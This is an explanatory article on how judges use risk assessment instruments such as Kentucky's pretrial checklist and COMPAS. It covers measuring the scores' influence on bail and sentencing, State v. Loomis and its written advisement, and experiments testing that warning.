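# How judges use risk assessment scores in bail and sentencing

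## Risk scores, recommendations and the judge's decision

A risk assessment instrument is a checklist or statistical model that uses facts about a defendant to estimate how likely that person is to be arrested again or miss a court date. Judges in the United States see these estimates when they decide whether to release an arrested person before trial and, in many states, when they sentence someone. The estimate is advisory, so it does not bind the judge, but its legal status does not establish whether it influences the judge's decision.

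Kentucky has used risk scores for defendants before trial since 1976 (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). By 2020, every state used a risk assessment tool somewhere in its criminal justice system, according to an Electronic Privacy Information Center survey cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of the research, found that most of these tools add up weighted factors. It found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

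The scores that judges depart from are also fairly rough estimates. The review reports accuracy figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court or got arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.

### Bail and sentencing

After an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant may leave jail while the case is pending. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as check-ins or electronic monitoring, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay, and McKay reports that he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days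 in jail can make someone lose a job, and they raise the chance of conviction because people in jail plead guilty more often.

The legal aim of bail is narrow: the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. The information a judge may use is broad. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists the strength of the evidence, criminal history, family ties, work, housing, and mental health and substance use, along with argument from both sides and input from victims. (The organization, APPR for short, helps courts adopt the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a pretrial instrument that scores risk from age, the current charge and criminal history.)

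A judge has more to consider at sentencing than at bail, because the defendant has been convicted and punishment has purposes, such as retribution, that have little to do with forecasting. The judge reads a presentence report on the defendant's background, which in many places includes a risk score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The law varies by state. Iowa's Supreme Court held in 2019 that a sentencing judge "may consider" such assessments. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, allowed the use of COMPAS, a proprietary instrument, only if a written advisement about its limits accompanies the score.

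Judges may override, or depart from, a recommendation for different reasons in bail and sentencing. A judge who sets money bail for a defendant rated low-risk probably doubts the estimate or thinks even a low risk justifies bail. At sentencing, a judge may fully accept the estimate but imprison a low-risk defendant because they think the crime deserves prison.

### One score, from the jail to the judge

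From 2011 to 2013, pretrial services officers in Kentucky interviewed defendants after booking and scored them on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. For example, a hypothetical defendant on a minor charge who has a verified local address but no verified means of support (1 point), an earlier failure to appear (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 7. If he also had another case pending, his score would rise by 7 points to 14.

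The officer then converted the total into a risk level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 to 24. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offense, and could mention the risk level. The judge never heard the points and decided in a few minutes. If the officer mentioned the level, the judge would have heard that the invented defendant was moderate risk at either 7 or 13 points, but high risk at 14.

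*Triage Score* (2026) describes a different process in Utah, where judges logged in to an online system and made the first release decision without a hearing. They based it on the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history search they chose to run and, in some cases, the PSA.

A risk score gives the judge a prediction. Turning it into a recommendation requires a rule that assigns an action to each risk level, and people have to choose that rule. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which set the cutoff at 14 points. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched the rate at which judges were already releasing people without money bail, and that a cutoff of 2 would have recommended less leniency than they were showing. The checklist and the ranking of defendants would have been the same under all three cutoffs.

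Data cannot determine the risk level at which a court should start requiring money bail, because courts that trust the same scores from the same instrument can weigh the two possible errors differently. Suppose a court thinks that one missed court date or new arrest is as bad as setting money bail for four people who would have caused no trouble. It should start requiring money bail at a risk of 20 percent, where the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A court that considers the two errors equally bad should start at 50 percent.

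Courts that use the PSA make this choice locally. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to bring together judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys, jail staff and others to decide what release level goes in each box of a grid. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sorts pairs of scores into five levels and moves a defendant up one level if the instrument flags violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says the grid should never include detention or financial conditions. But in Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turns PSA scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, the local name for release without payment (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

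### What "advisory" can mean

Courts and legislatures use the word for several arrangements, alone or in combination. In its simplest sense, it means the judge may disagree. APPR says of the PSA that the final decision always lies with the judge.

A court can also rule that the score must not be the deciding factor, so the judge needs other grounds for the decision. This limits the reasons a judge can rely on, but it may have little effect on the outcome, because a judge can follow the score in every case and still satisfy the rule by citing other grounds each time.

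Some systems let judges override the recommendation only if they give a reason. In Kentucky, the reason could be as short as saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. This took very little effort, though still more than agreeing with the recommendation. APPR's guide also adds some pressure to follow recommendations by advising jurisdictions to limit the situations that justify exceptions, in case exceptions overshadow the rule.

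Warnings, such as the advisement that *Loomis* requires, are meant to change how judges interpret risk scores without changing judges' powers.

These rules concern what a judge may or must do, but a judge can follow them all and still give the score a great deal of weight or none.

### Agreement and influence

The easiest figure for courts to count is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation. It is a poor guide to influence, which is how much seeing the score or recommendation changes judges' decisions. Two hypothetical courts, each with 100 cases, illustrate the difference.

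| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches if the judge does not see the recommendation | 70 | 35 |
| Matches if the judge sees it | 76 | 50 |
| Change | 6 | 15 |

The risk assessment tool matters more in court B than in court A, because the net number of decisions it changed was two and a half times as high. Counting overrides would suggest the opposite, since judges override the recommendation in 50 cases in court B and 24 in court A.

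Frequent agreement between judges and a tool whose recommendations they haven't seen is unsurprising, because both use much of the same information. Some decisions would also match by chance. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants without money bail and sets money bail for the other 20, and a tool recommends the same split, about 68 decisions would match even if the two were unrelated. About 64 of those would be releases and 4 would be money bail.

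The change in agreement is a net figure. Court A's six extra matches could come from six decisions that moved toward the recommendation, or from ten that moved toward it and four that moved away because the judge distrusted the tool. Nobody can tell which happened by looking at individual cases. D'Amour (2025) makes this point about loan officers in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, noting that once an officer has decided a case with assistance, nobody can observe how the same officer would have decided it without assistance.

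### How researchers measure influence

Researchers cannot observe the same case decided both with and without a score, so they compare groups of cases. In a randomized trial, chance determines which case files include the score, so any difference between the two groups beyond sampling error comes from the score. Researchers in Dane County and Utah ran such trials with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). But a judge who has learned the tool's pattern from scored cases may apply it to unscored ones, which would shrink the measured difference.

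Without an experiment, researchers can compare decisions before and after a court adopts an instrument. Other things also change during that time, so careful studies add a comparison group. Stevenson and Doleac, for instance, compared Virginia offenses that were eligible for risk assessment with offenses that were not. If sentences for both groups change by the same amount, the instrument probably isn't the cause.

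Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Defendants with 13 and 14 points on Kentucky's checklist differ little, so a sudden jump in money bail between them is probably due to the cutoff. The result applies to people near the cutoff and may not hold for others. It also combines the effects of everything that changes at the cutoff, which in Kentucky after June 2011 meant both the risk level and the recommendation.

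All three designs can measure influence from decisions alone, which court records contain. Determining whether that influence improved anything also requires outcomes, and the records of these are incomplete because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which the judge's decisions determine which cases have an outcome, or "label".

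Missing outcomes for detained defendants can create a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 100 defendants share a score, and judges release 60 and detain 40. Of the 60, 12 miss court. If all 100 had been released, the rate of missed court could have been anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the detained had missed court, to 52 percent, if all of them had. Applying the 20 percent rate of the released to the detained would assume that judges chose at random among people with equal scores, which they probably did not. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanor, which databases do not record. A defendant who seems responsible may be more likely both to win release and to return to court.

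A randomized trial solves part of this problem. Random assignment puts about the same proportion of people who would miss court in both groups, so the unknown proportion cancels when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate the difference in error rates, though not either rate itself, provided that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

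### What judges might do with a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on risk assessments in the studies they review, and describe the effects so far as modest at most, though those studies cover only a few instruments. Judges might be expected to defer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. They also have an incentive to defer, since a recommendation lets them share the blame for a mistake. As McKay notes, a bail judge's mistake becomes visible only when the judge was lenient and something went wrong; nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have come back. If judges did defer, they should agree with the recommendations much more often than they would without seeing them.

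Judges may instead ignore the score, because they distrust it or because it repeats what they already know from the file. Their decisions could then match the score in 70 percent or more of cases even though it had no influence on them.

A third possibility is that judges follow the score only when it supports what they were already inclined to do, or only for some kinds of defendants. The average effect could then be close to zero even if some groups gain or lose a good deal, and a study that reports only the average would miss these effects.

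Most of these instruments were designed in the hope that judges would treat the score as one useful fact among others. Judges would then override the recommendation mostly when they knew something relevant that the checklist leaves out, and their decisions would turn out better than the recommended ones. The last of these expectations is the hardest to check, because when a judge overrides a recommendation and jails someone, no one can observe what that person would have done if released.

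## State v. Loomis and its written warning

In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores at sentencing and required the written advisement to accompany them. To uphold Loomis's sentence, the court had to decide how much the score had influenced the trial judge, and it largely accepted his own account.

### The charges, the scores and the sentence

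In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five crimes because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in," which in Wisconsin lets the judge raise the sentence because of them, up to the maximum for the crimes the defendant admits. For Loomis that maximum was seventeen and a half years, according to Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

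The trial judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. Northpointe designed COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. According to Bradley, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted it statewide in 2012, but the department's spokesman told Murphy of *Urban Milwaukee* that it did so in 2010.

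Staff complete the assessment from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. One part covers needs that a program might address, such as housing, work and substance abuse. The other part estimates the risks of offending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, and shows each as a bar on a chart with a scale from 1 to 10. Only the risk part was at issue in the case.

Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. According to its 2015 guide for practitioners, the scores are based largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates and drug use. Loomis's report listed 21 questions about his history and the answers, which included 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He scored high on all three risk scales.

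The presentence report also carried a caution from the Department of Corrections. According to the caution, the scores were meant to identify offenders who could benefit from programs and to choose what supervision should address. They were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether the person went to prison. The prosecutor used them for that anyway, telling Horne that the three high risk scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence."

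Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and an extremely high risk of reoffending, which he inferred from Loomis's record, his "history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools that have been utilized." He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

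The scores took up a small part of the hearing. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which Wall, Blanco and colleagues later filed in the case for the federal government, describes Horne reviewing Loomis's criminal history at length, along with his patchy work record and treatment needs. Horne called the crime "extremely serious" and faulted Loomis for playing down his part in it.

### Three due process claims

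Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and appealed when Horne refused. He argued that using the risk scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis first objected that the formula was secret. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and in Wisconsin this includes a right to check the presentence report. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on information in a presentence report that the defense never saw. Loomis argued that he was in the same position as the defendant in *Gardner*. Bradley disagreed, because Loomis had seen the same copy of the assessment as Horne. He could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

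That let Loomis correct a mistaken count of his arrests, but he had no way to argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight. The staff who had filled in the form could not help him either. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by Loomis's lawyer (Rosenberg, 2016), quotes a department manual reminding staff that their training did not cover how the questions were weighted. Staff were to consult a supervisor if a court wanted testimony about the weights.

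Wall and colleagues conceded that a hidden formula might contain scoring errors or a flawed method that a defendant could not effectively counter with other evidence. They pointed out that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed public instruments. But they thought Wisconsin's court had reached the right result, and they compared the score to the confidential sentencing recommendations that federal probation officers may give judges. Federal appeals courts allow these recommendations if the defendant can see the underlying facts. The comparison is fair on disclosure. It is less reassuring about the score's influence on judges, because a judge knows that a probation officer's recommendation is an opinion but may mistake a number on a chart for a measurement.

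The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. A New York study found its predictions satisfactory. Reviewers in California reported in 2007 that they had no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The justices said they were in no position to judge the science.

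Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS estimates how people with similar histories behave as a group, and Northpointe acknowledges in its own guide that the tool does not predict what a given person will do. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers by risk. The Department of Corrections gives the example of someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offense.

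Bradley accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise due process problems. She saw no violation when the judge weighed the score alongside facts about the defendant, because it then added to what the judge knew. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases, and she expected judges to use similar discretion. One argument for her position is that a judge who thinks a man with twelve arrests will probably offend again is also generalizing from other people, without any data.

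Loomis's last claim concerned gender. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took gender into account, but they could not agree how because the formula was secret. Loomis believed that being male raised his score. The state said that the program used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women, a step called norming. Because men reoffend more often than women, norming may give a man a lower score than he would get if ranked against everybody.

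The court did not settle which account was right. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that Horne had relied on gender. The court did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down Oklahoma's different beer-buying ages for men and women on equal protection grounds in 1976.

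### The permitted uses, the limits and the five cautions

After rejecting all three claims, the court set rules for later cases. A judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison
- assessing whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and the response if the offender violates them

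A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits in a written advisement, which must also give the judge five cautions:

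- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population. Courts and agencies must keep monitoring such tools and re-norming them as populations change.
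- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. It did not develop it for sentencing.

Bradley wanted the advisement to change with the evidence. For instance, if Wisconsin completed a validation study, the caution that none had been completed should be removed or updated with the results.

### Can a score inform supervision without deciding prison?

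The permitted uses of the scores are hard to separate from the limits on them. For many defendants, the alternative to prison is supervision in the community, so a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison. A score that helps the judge reach that conclusion therefore also helps decide on prison. Horne cited the risk tools as evidence that Loomis would reoffend, and cited that risk as a reason for ruling out probation.

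Diversion raises the same problem. Suppose two defendants are convicted of the same crime, which would ordinarily bring a prison term. COMPAS rates one low-risk and the other high-risk, and the judge diverts the low-risk defendant to a treatment program. The judge can truthfully say that the crime alone justifies prison for the high-risk defendant. But if the two cases were otherwise alike, the score is the only reason the judge treated them differently.

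Lawyers could try to reconcile the rules by using the score only in the defendant's favor. The crime would determine who is bound for prison, and a low score could then spare some of those people. This reading fits the court's permission to use scores for diversion, but not its permission to use them to assess whether supervision is safe, because that assessment can also count against the defendant. It also conflicts with a National Center for State Courts principle, which Bradley quoted with approval, that a score should neither aggravate nor mitigate the severity of a sanction.

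"Determine" could also mean "decide alone." Bradley seems to read it this way when she applies the rules to Loomis, because she finds that the score "was not determinative" on prison, severity or supervision. A score could then count toward prison as long as other reasons supported prison too. This is probably the most accurate description of what the court allowed, but it means that the ban on using scores to determine imprisonment adds little to the duty to give independent reasons.

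On a more principled reading, the seriousness of the crime sets the most punishment a person deserves, and the judge may consider risk when choosing among sentences below that limit. Bradley quoted scholars who warn against using forecasts to give offenders more time than they morally deserve. The Indiana Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the main out-of-state precedent. It held that scores from two other instruments could not serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or set the total length of a sentence, but that a judge could use them to decide "the manner in which a sentence is to be served." The manner may matter most to a defendant who could serve a four-year sentence either in prison or at home under supervision.

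Setting the conditions of supervision is the one permitted use that avoids the problem. Once the judge has chosen supervision on other grounds, a score can help decide how often someone must report or take a drug test, and nobody goes to prison because of it.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the ruling as unusually sophisticated but doubted that judges could obey it. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), he said that, other things being equal, a high score will make someone much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

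### "The sentence would have been exactly the same"

At the hearing on Loomis's request for a new sentence, Horne said that he had considered the usual sentencing factors and then noted that the COMPAS score was consistent with his analysis. He called the score "simply corroborative" and said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had not included it.

The state supreme court accepted this. Bradley concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight." Horne had not seen the five cautions, because the court had not yet written them, but Bradley did not think this mattered. The cautions were meant partly to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and Horne said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He had also seen the department's own caution in the presentence report.

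Horne's statement is good evidence that he believed the other factors were enough to justify the sentence, and the transcript supports him. It is much weaker evidence about the score's influence, because neither he nor the appeals court could observe what he would have done without the score. He also made the statement at a hearing where the defendant wanted the sentence thrown out, and admitting that the score had mattered would have helped the defendant's case.

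A hypothetical example shows how sincere statements like his can mislead. Suppose judges send 80 of 100 defendants to prison when they see a high score, and 70 of 100 comparable defendants when they see no score. Leaving chance aside, at least ten of the 80 went to prison because of the score. In each of the 80 cases, the judge could cite a serious crime and a long record and honestly say that the score had made no difference, but at least ten of those statements would be false and nobody could tell which ones.

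COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, and Horne had read Loomis's. This makes his claim more believable, since a judge who knew about twelve arrests and repeated failures on supervision might well have refused probation without the score. But it also means that the score did little to corroborate the file. If their agreement made Horne more confident, he was counting some of the same facts twice.

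His claim is also easier to believe about the refusal of probation than about the number of years. Horne gave four years on one count and seven on the other, dividing each between prison and supervision. Few people could be sure that one item in a file had not changed any of those numbers by six months. Rosenberg described a separate case in which Horne had wrongly believed that Loomis was involved in the death of someone he had sold prescription drugs to. Both sides agreed that this was an error, and the correction led to a modified sentence in that case. A mistake about a death is much more serious than a risk score, but the episode shows that a single piece of information could change what Horne thought Loomis deserved.

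Others read the original sentencing remarks differently from the court. Rosenberg said the state had admitted on appeal that Horne relied on COMPAS, after arguing in the trial court that he had not. ProPublica's reporters wrote that Horne had cited the high scores to justify the sentence.

Strong arguments nevertheless support the court's approach. Appeals courts review sentences for legal error based on the record. Wisconsin law presumes that a sentencing judge acted reasonably and requires a defendant to prove reliance on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence. Without such a rule, anyone with a COMPAS score in the file could demand a new hearing, where the judge would read the same criminal record. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Federal law similarly lets courts treat a constitutional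 error at sentencing as harmless if it is clear from the record that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it.

These are good reasons for leaving Loomis's sentence in place, but Horne's statement does not measure how much the score influenced the sentence. By accepting the statement, the court also showed other judges that a sentence will probably survive an appeal if they list the crime and the defendant's record and call the score corroborative.

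### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that readers would misunderstand the decision because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Her concurrence cited dictionary definitions under which to rely on something is to depend on it or place full confidence in it, while to consider something is to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

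The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear in extreme cases. A judge who imposes whatever sentence the chart suggests is relying on the score, and one who only glances at it is not. But her definition of considering includes "weigh," and weighing a score along with everything else means that it will sometimes change the sentence in a close case. That sentence then depends on the score. Her rule makes more sense if "rely" means trusting the score without examining it, but then the rule is about the judge's attitude, which an appeals court can assess only from what the judge chooses to say.

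The majority did not keep to Roggensack's wording. It quoted *State v. Samsa* (2015), in which Wisconsin's court of appeals approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing without addressing the due process questions. That court called COMPAS "merely one tool" and left judges free to "rely on portions of the assessment" while rejecting others. When Loomis took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court, Wisconsin's lawyers used wording closer to Roggensack's. Their *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) described a trial court that "considers—but does not base the sentence upon" a risk assessment. Kentucky goes further by requiring sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment, and Washington requires its judges to do so if a report is available.

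Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required any judge who considers COMPAS to discuss on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. An appeals court could then review the judge's reasoning about the tool. Under the majority's rule, it can check only whether the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

Abrahamson's account of the case suggests how hard this would be. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over her objection. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. If seven justices with full briefing could not find out how the program worked, a trial judge with a crowded calendar is unlikely to do better. A trial judge could still usefully discuss the published evidence. Abrahamson cited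 a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A judge who knew that would have good reason to doubt that a high score added much to what was already in the file.

### The case against the warning

Many critics consider the advisement the weakest part of the ruling. *State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that the advisement was unlikely to make judges properly skeptical. It objected that the cautions don't indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, that judges lack the information to evaluate the tool, and that both official enthusiasm and ordinary psychology push judges toward using it.

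The caution about race, for example, mentions that studies have "raised questions" but not how strong the criticism is. ProPublica's analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed this, and the comment cites a more cautious reanalysis. A judge who reads only the advisement learns that there is a concern but not whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or as a 4.

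Judges would also find it hard to act on that caution. A judge who discounts high scores only for Black defendants makes race a factor in the sentence, which due process forbids, while discounting everyone's scores equally leaves any disparity between groups in place. The court did not explain what judges should do with the information.

The court had some reason to be vague. The studies disagreed, the justices had no expertise in the statistics, and they could only have guessed at how much judges should discount the scores. Too much skepticism can also do harm, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment acknowledged, because a judge who ignores the scores will miss some low-risk people who could safely stay out of prison. But the court could have required the advisement to report error rates and cite the studies on both sides of the dispute. Judges could then have weighed the evidence themselves,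 without the justices having to decide which side was right.

Judges can evaluate the tool without knowing its formula if they have good studies of how well it performs on people like the defendant. They often hear from doctors and psychologists whose work they could not reproduce, and they judge that testimony by asking how well the method has performed. In 2016, Wisconsin had no good studies that would let judges do the same for the tool.

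The most serious of the three objections is psychological. The *Harvard Law Review* comment describes anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first number they see, even when that number is poor evidence. A judge who sees a higher risk than expected may lengthen the sentence without noticing. Thompson had similarly testified at Loomis's hearing that a court could easily be "swayed by the ink at the top of the COMPAS report," meaning the bar charts, and pay less attention to what was particular to the defendant. If anchoring works this way, a judge could read all five cautions, agree with them and still be affected. The comment supports this with general research on how people treat numbers and expert advice but cites no test of the advisement itself. Researchers have since run experiments on warnings of this kind.

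The comment's preferred remedy was to exclude instruments with secret methods, or to restrict their use until researchers had studied them further. That would deal with secrecy and with anchoring on the score. But judges would still predict reoffending by intuition, as they did long before COMPAS existed, and nobody can validate an unspoken hunch. A public instrument would answer the secrecy complaint better than a warning or a ban, though judges may anchor on its score just as easily.

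### After the ruling

Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. The Court requested a response from Wisconsin and then, in March 2017, invited the federal government to give its views. Writing for the government, Wall and colleagues advised against taking the case. They agreed that risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions that might eventually deserve the Court's attention. But they thought *Loomis* was a poor case for answering them, because the Wisconsin court had approved only narrow uses, nobody had established how COMPAS used gender, and any error was probably harmless given what Horne had said. The Court denied the petition on June 26, 2017, which left the state ruling in force but did not endorse its reasoning.

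The government's lawyers also described cases that might be harder to uphold, such as those where the defendant could not see the facts that went into the score, or where the score formed part of a sentencing "matrix" or set a "presumptive" prison term. Horne himself had said that risk assessments raised "legitimate issues" in settings such as bail, where they might carry substantial weight. On this view, the constitutional question depends partly on how closely the rules tie a score to an outcome, even if the score is called advisory.

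One of the five cautions, about the tool's use of a national sample, may have been partly out of date when the court wrote it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections issued a memo, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*, on January 15, 2016, six months before the ruling. It called norming the tool on a comparable local population an important step. Norming sets the group against which the program ranks a defendant. If the department did replace the national comparison group with a Wisconsin one, the caution no longer described newer reports, though Loomis's own scores were older than the memo.

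The other half of that caution, about the missing validation study, would still have applied. A validation study tests whether people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low scores, which norming alone cannot show. A new comparison group could move a defendant's score from 7 to 5 without changing how well the tool ranks people.

Validation also has to be repeated, as the advisement warns. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* explains why a New Mexico jail needed to do so. After the jail's previous check in 2020, pretrial detention policies changed, felony bookings became a larger share of the total, and the pandemic disrupted operations. The study concerns misconduct in jail, so its results would not transfer to sentencing in Wisconsin, but sentencing courts face the same kinds of change.

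Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) provides some later evidence on Wisconsin. Her student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, combined corrections department data with expert interviews. She found that COMPAS was valid as a general guide to reoffending, but a person's risk level might not correspond to sentence length. She concluded that judges deviate from the risk levels, and called for rigorous external validation studies and protocols encouraging judges to explain their decisions.

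Her finding about sentence length is consistent with judges obeying *Loomis*, which forbids using scores to determine severity. But judges who had never read the advisement could produce the same result, because sentences depend heavily on the crime. A weak match between scores and sentences also does not rule out influence. If every high score added six months to the defendant's sentence, differences of many years between sentences for different crimes could easily hide the effect.

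## Experiments that tested the Loomis warning

The *Harvard Law Review* comment expressed doubt that the *Loomis* advisement would reduce the influence of a risk score. Researchers have tested versions of the warning in experiments on members of the public rather than judges. The warnings changed participants' views of the risk but usually not their decisions, and the strongest version led people to reject good advice.

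### How much a score changes people's minds

A warning can weaken a score's influence only if the score has some. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured that influence by having people make a decision before seeing the advice. They showed 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of past convictions and juvenile charges.

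Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the program was correct for 68 percent of defendants and that their answers did not have to match it. The researchers built this program from Broward County data because COMPAS's formula is secret, which makes it unclear exactly what its scores predict. The program and COMPAS were about equally accurate.

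Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6 percent. They switched to the program's prediction 340 times and away from it 50 times.

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and program agree | 3,692 | 3,982 |
| Only the participant predicts a new crime | 1,149 | 939 |
| Only the program predicts a new crime | 309 | 229 |

Participants agreed with the program 72 percent of the time before they saw its prediction and 77 percent of the time afterward, so most of the 77 percent is not evidence of deference.

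Participants made twice as many changes in the lenient direction as in the harsh direction (260 against 130), and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice to expect no new crime had a stronger effect than advice to expect one. But participants were harsher than the program to start with, so its lenient predictions contradicted them much more often. Lenient advice removed 18 percent of the disagreements it could have removed, and harsh advice removed 26 percent, so by that measure participants gave way to harsh advice at least as readily.

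The advice also affected confidence. Participants whose first answer matched the program's ended up about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, than those whose first answer differed. A score that is "simply corroborative," as Judge Horne described Loomis's, can make a judge surer of a decision without changing it. The agreement rate does not measure this effect.

### What the warnings changed

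Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warning required by the Wisconsin court. They recruited 878 American laypeople with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, participants first decided without knowing the machine's prediction.

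The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but had no detectable effect on whether they granted bail, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

Because bail was a yes-or-no choice, a warning could change a person's risk estimate without changing their decision. Someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50 percent would still refuse it if the warning lowered their estimate from 75 to 65 percent. A change that small can affect the decision only when the estimate is already close to the person's cutoff.

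*Loomis* governs sentencing, which allows finer adjustments than bail does. A judge can add or remove a few months from a prison term, so a change in estimated risk that alters no bail decisions could still shorten some sentences. The bail results therefore don't rule out an effect on sentence length.

The advice may also have had little influence to begin with. If advice changes about 8 answers in 100, as it did in 2019, a warning that halved its influence would affect only about 4 in 100, and an experiment could miss an effect that small.

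Engel and Grgić-Hlača then changed the design to address several objections. One was that laypeople may not understand a court's prose, so some participants read the warnings in plain language. The results were essentially the same.

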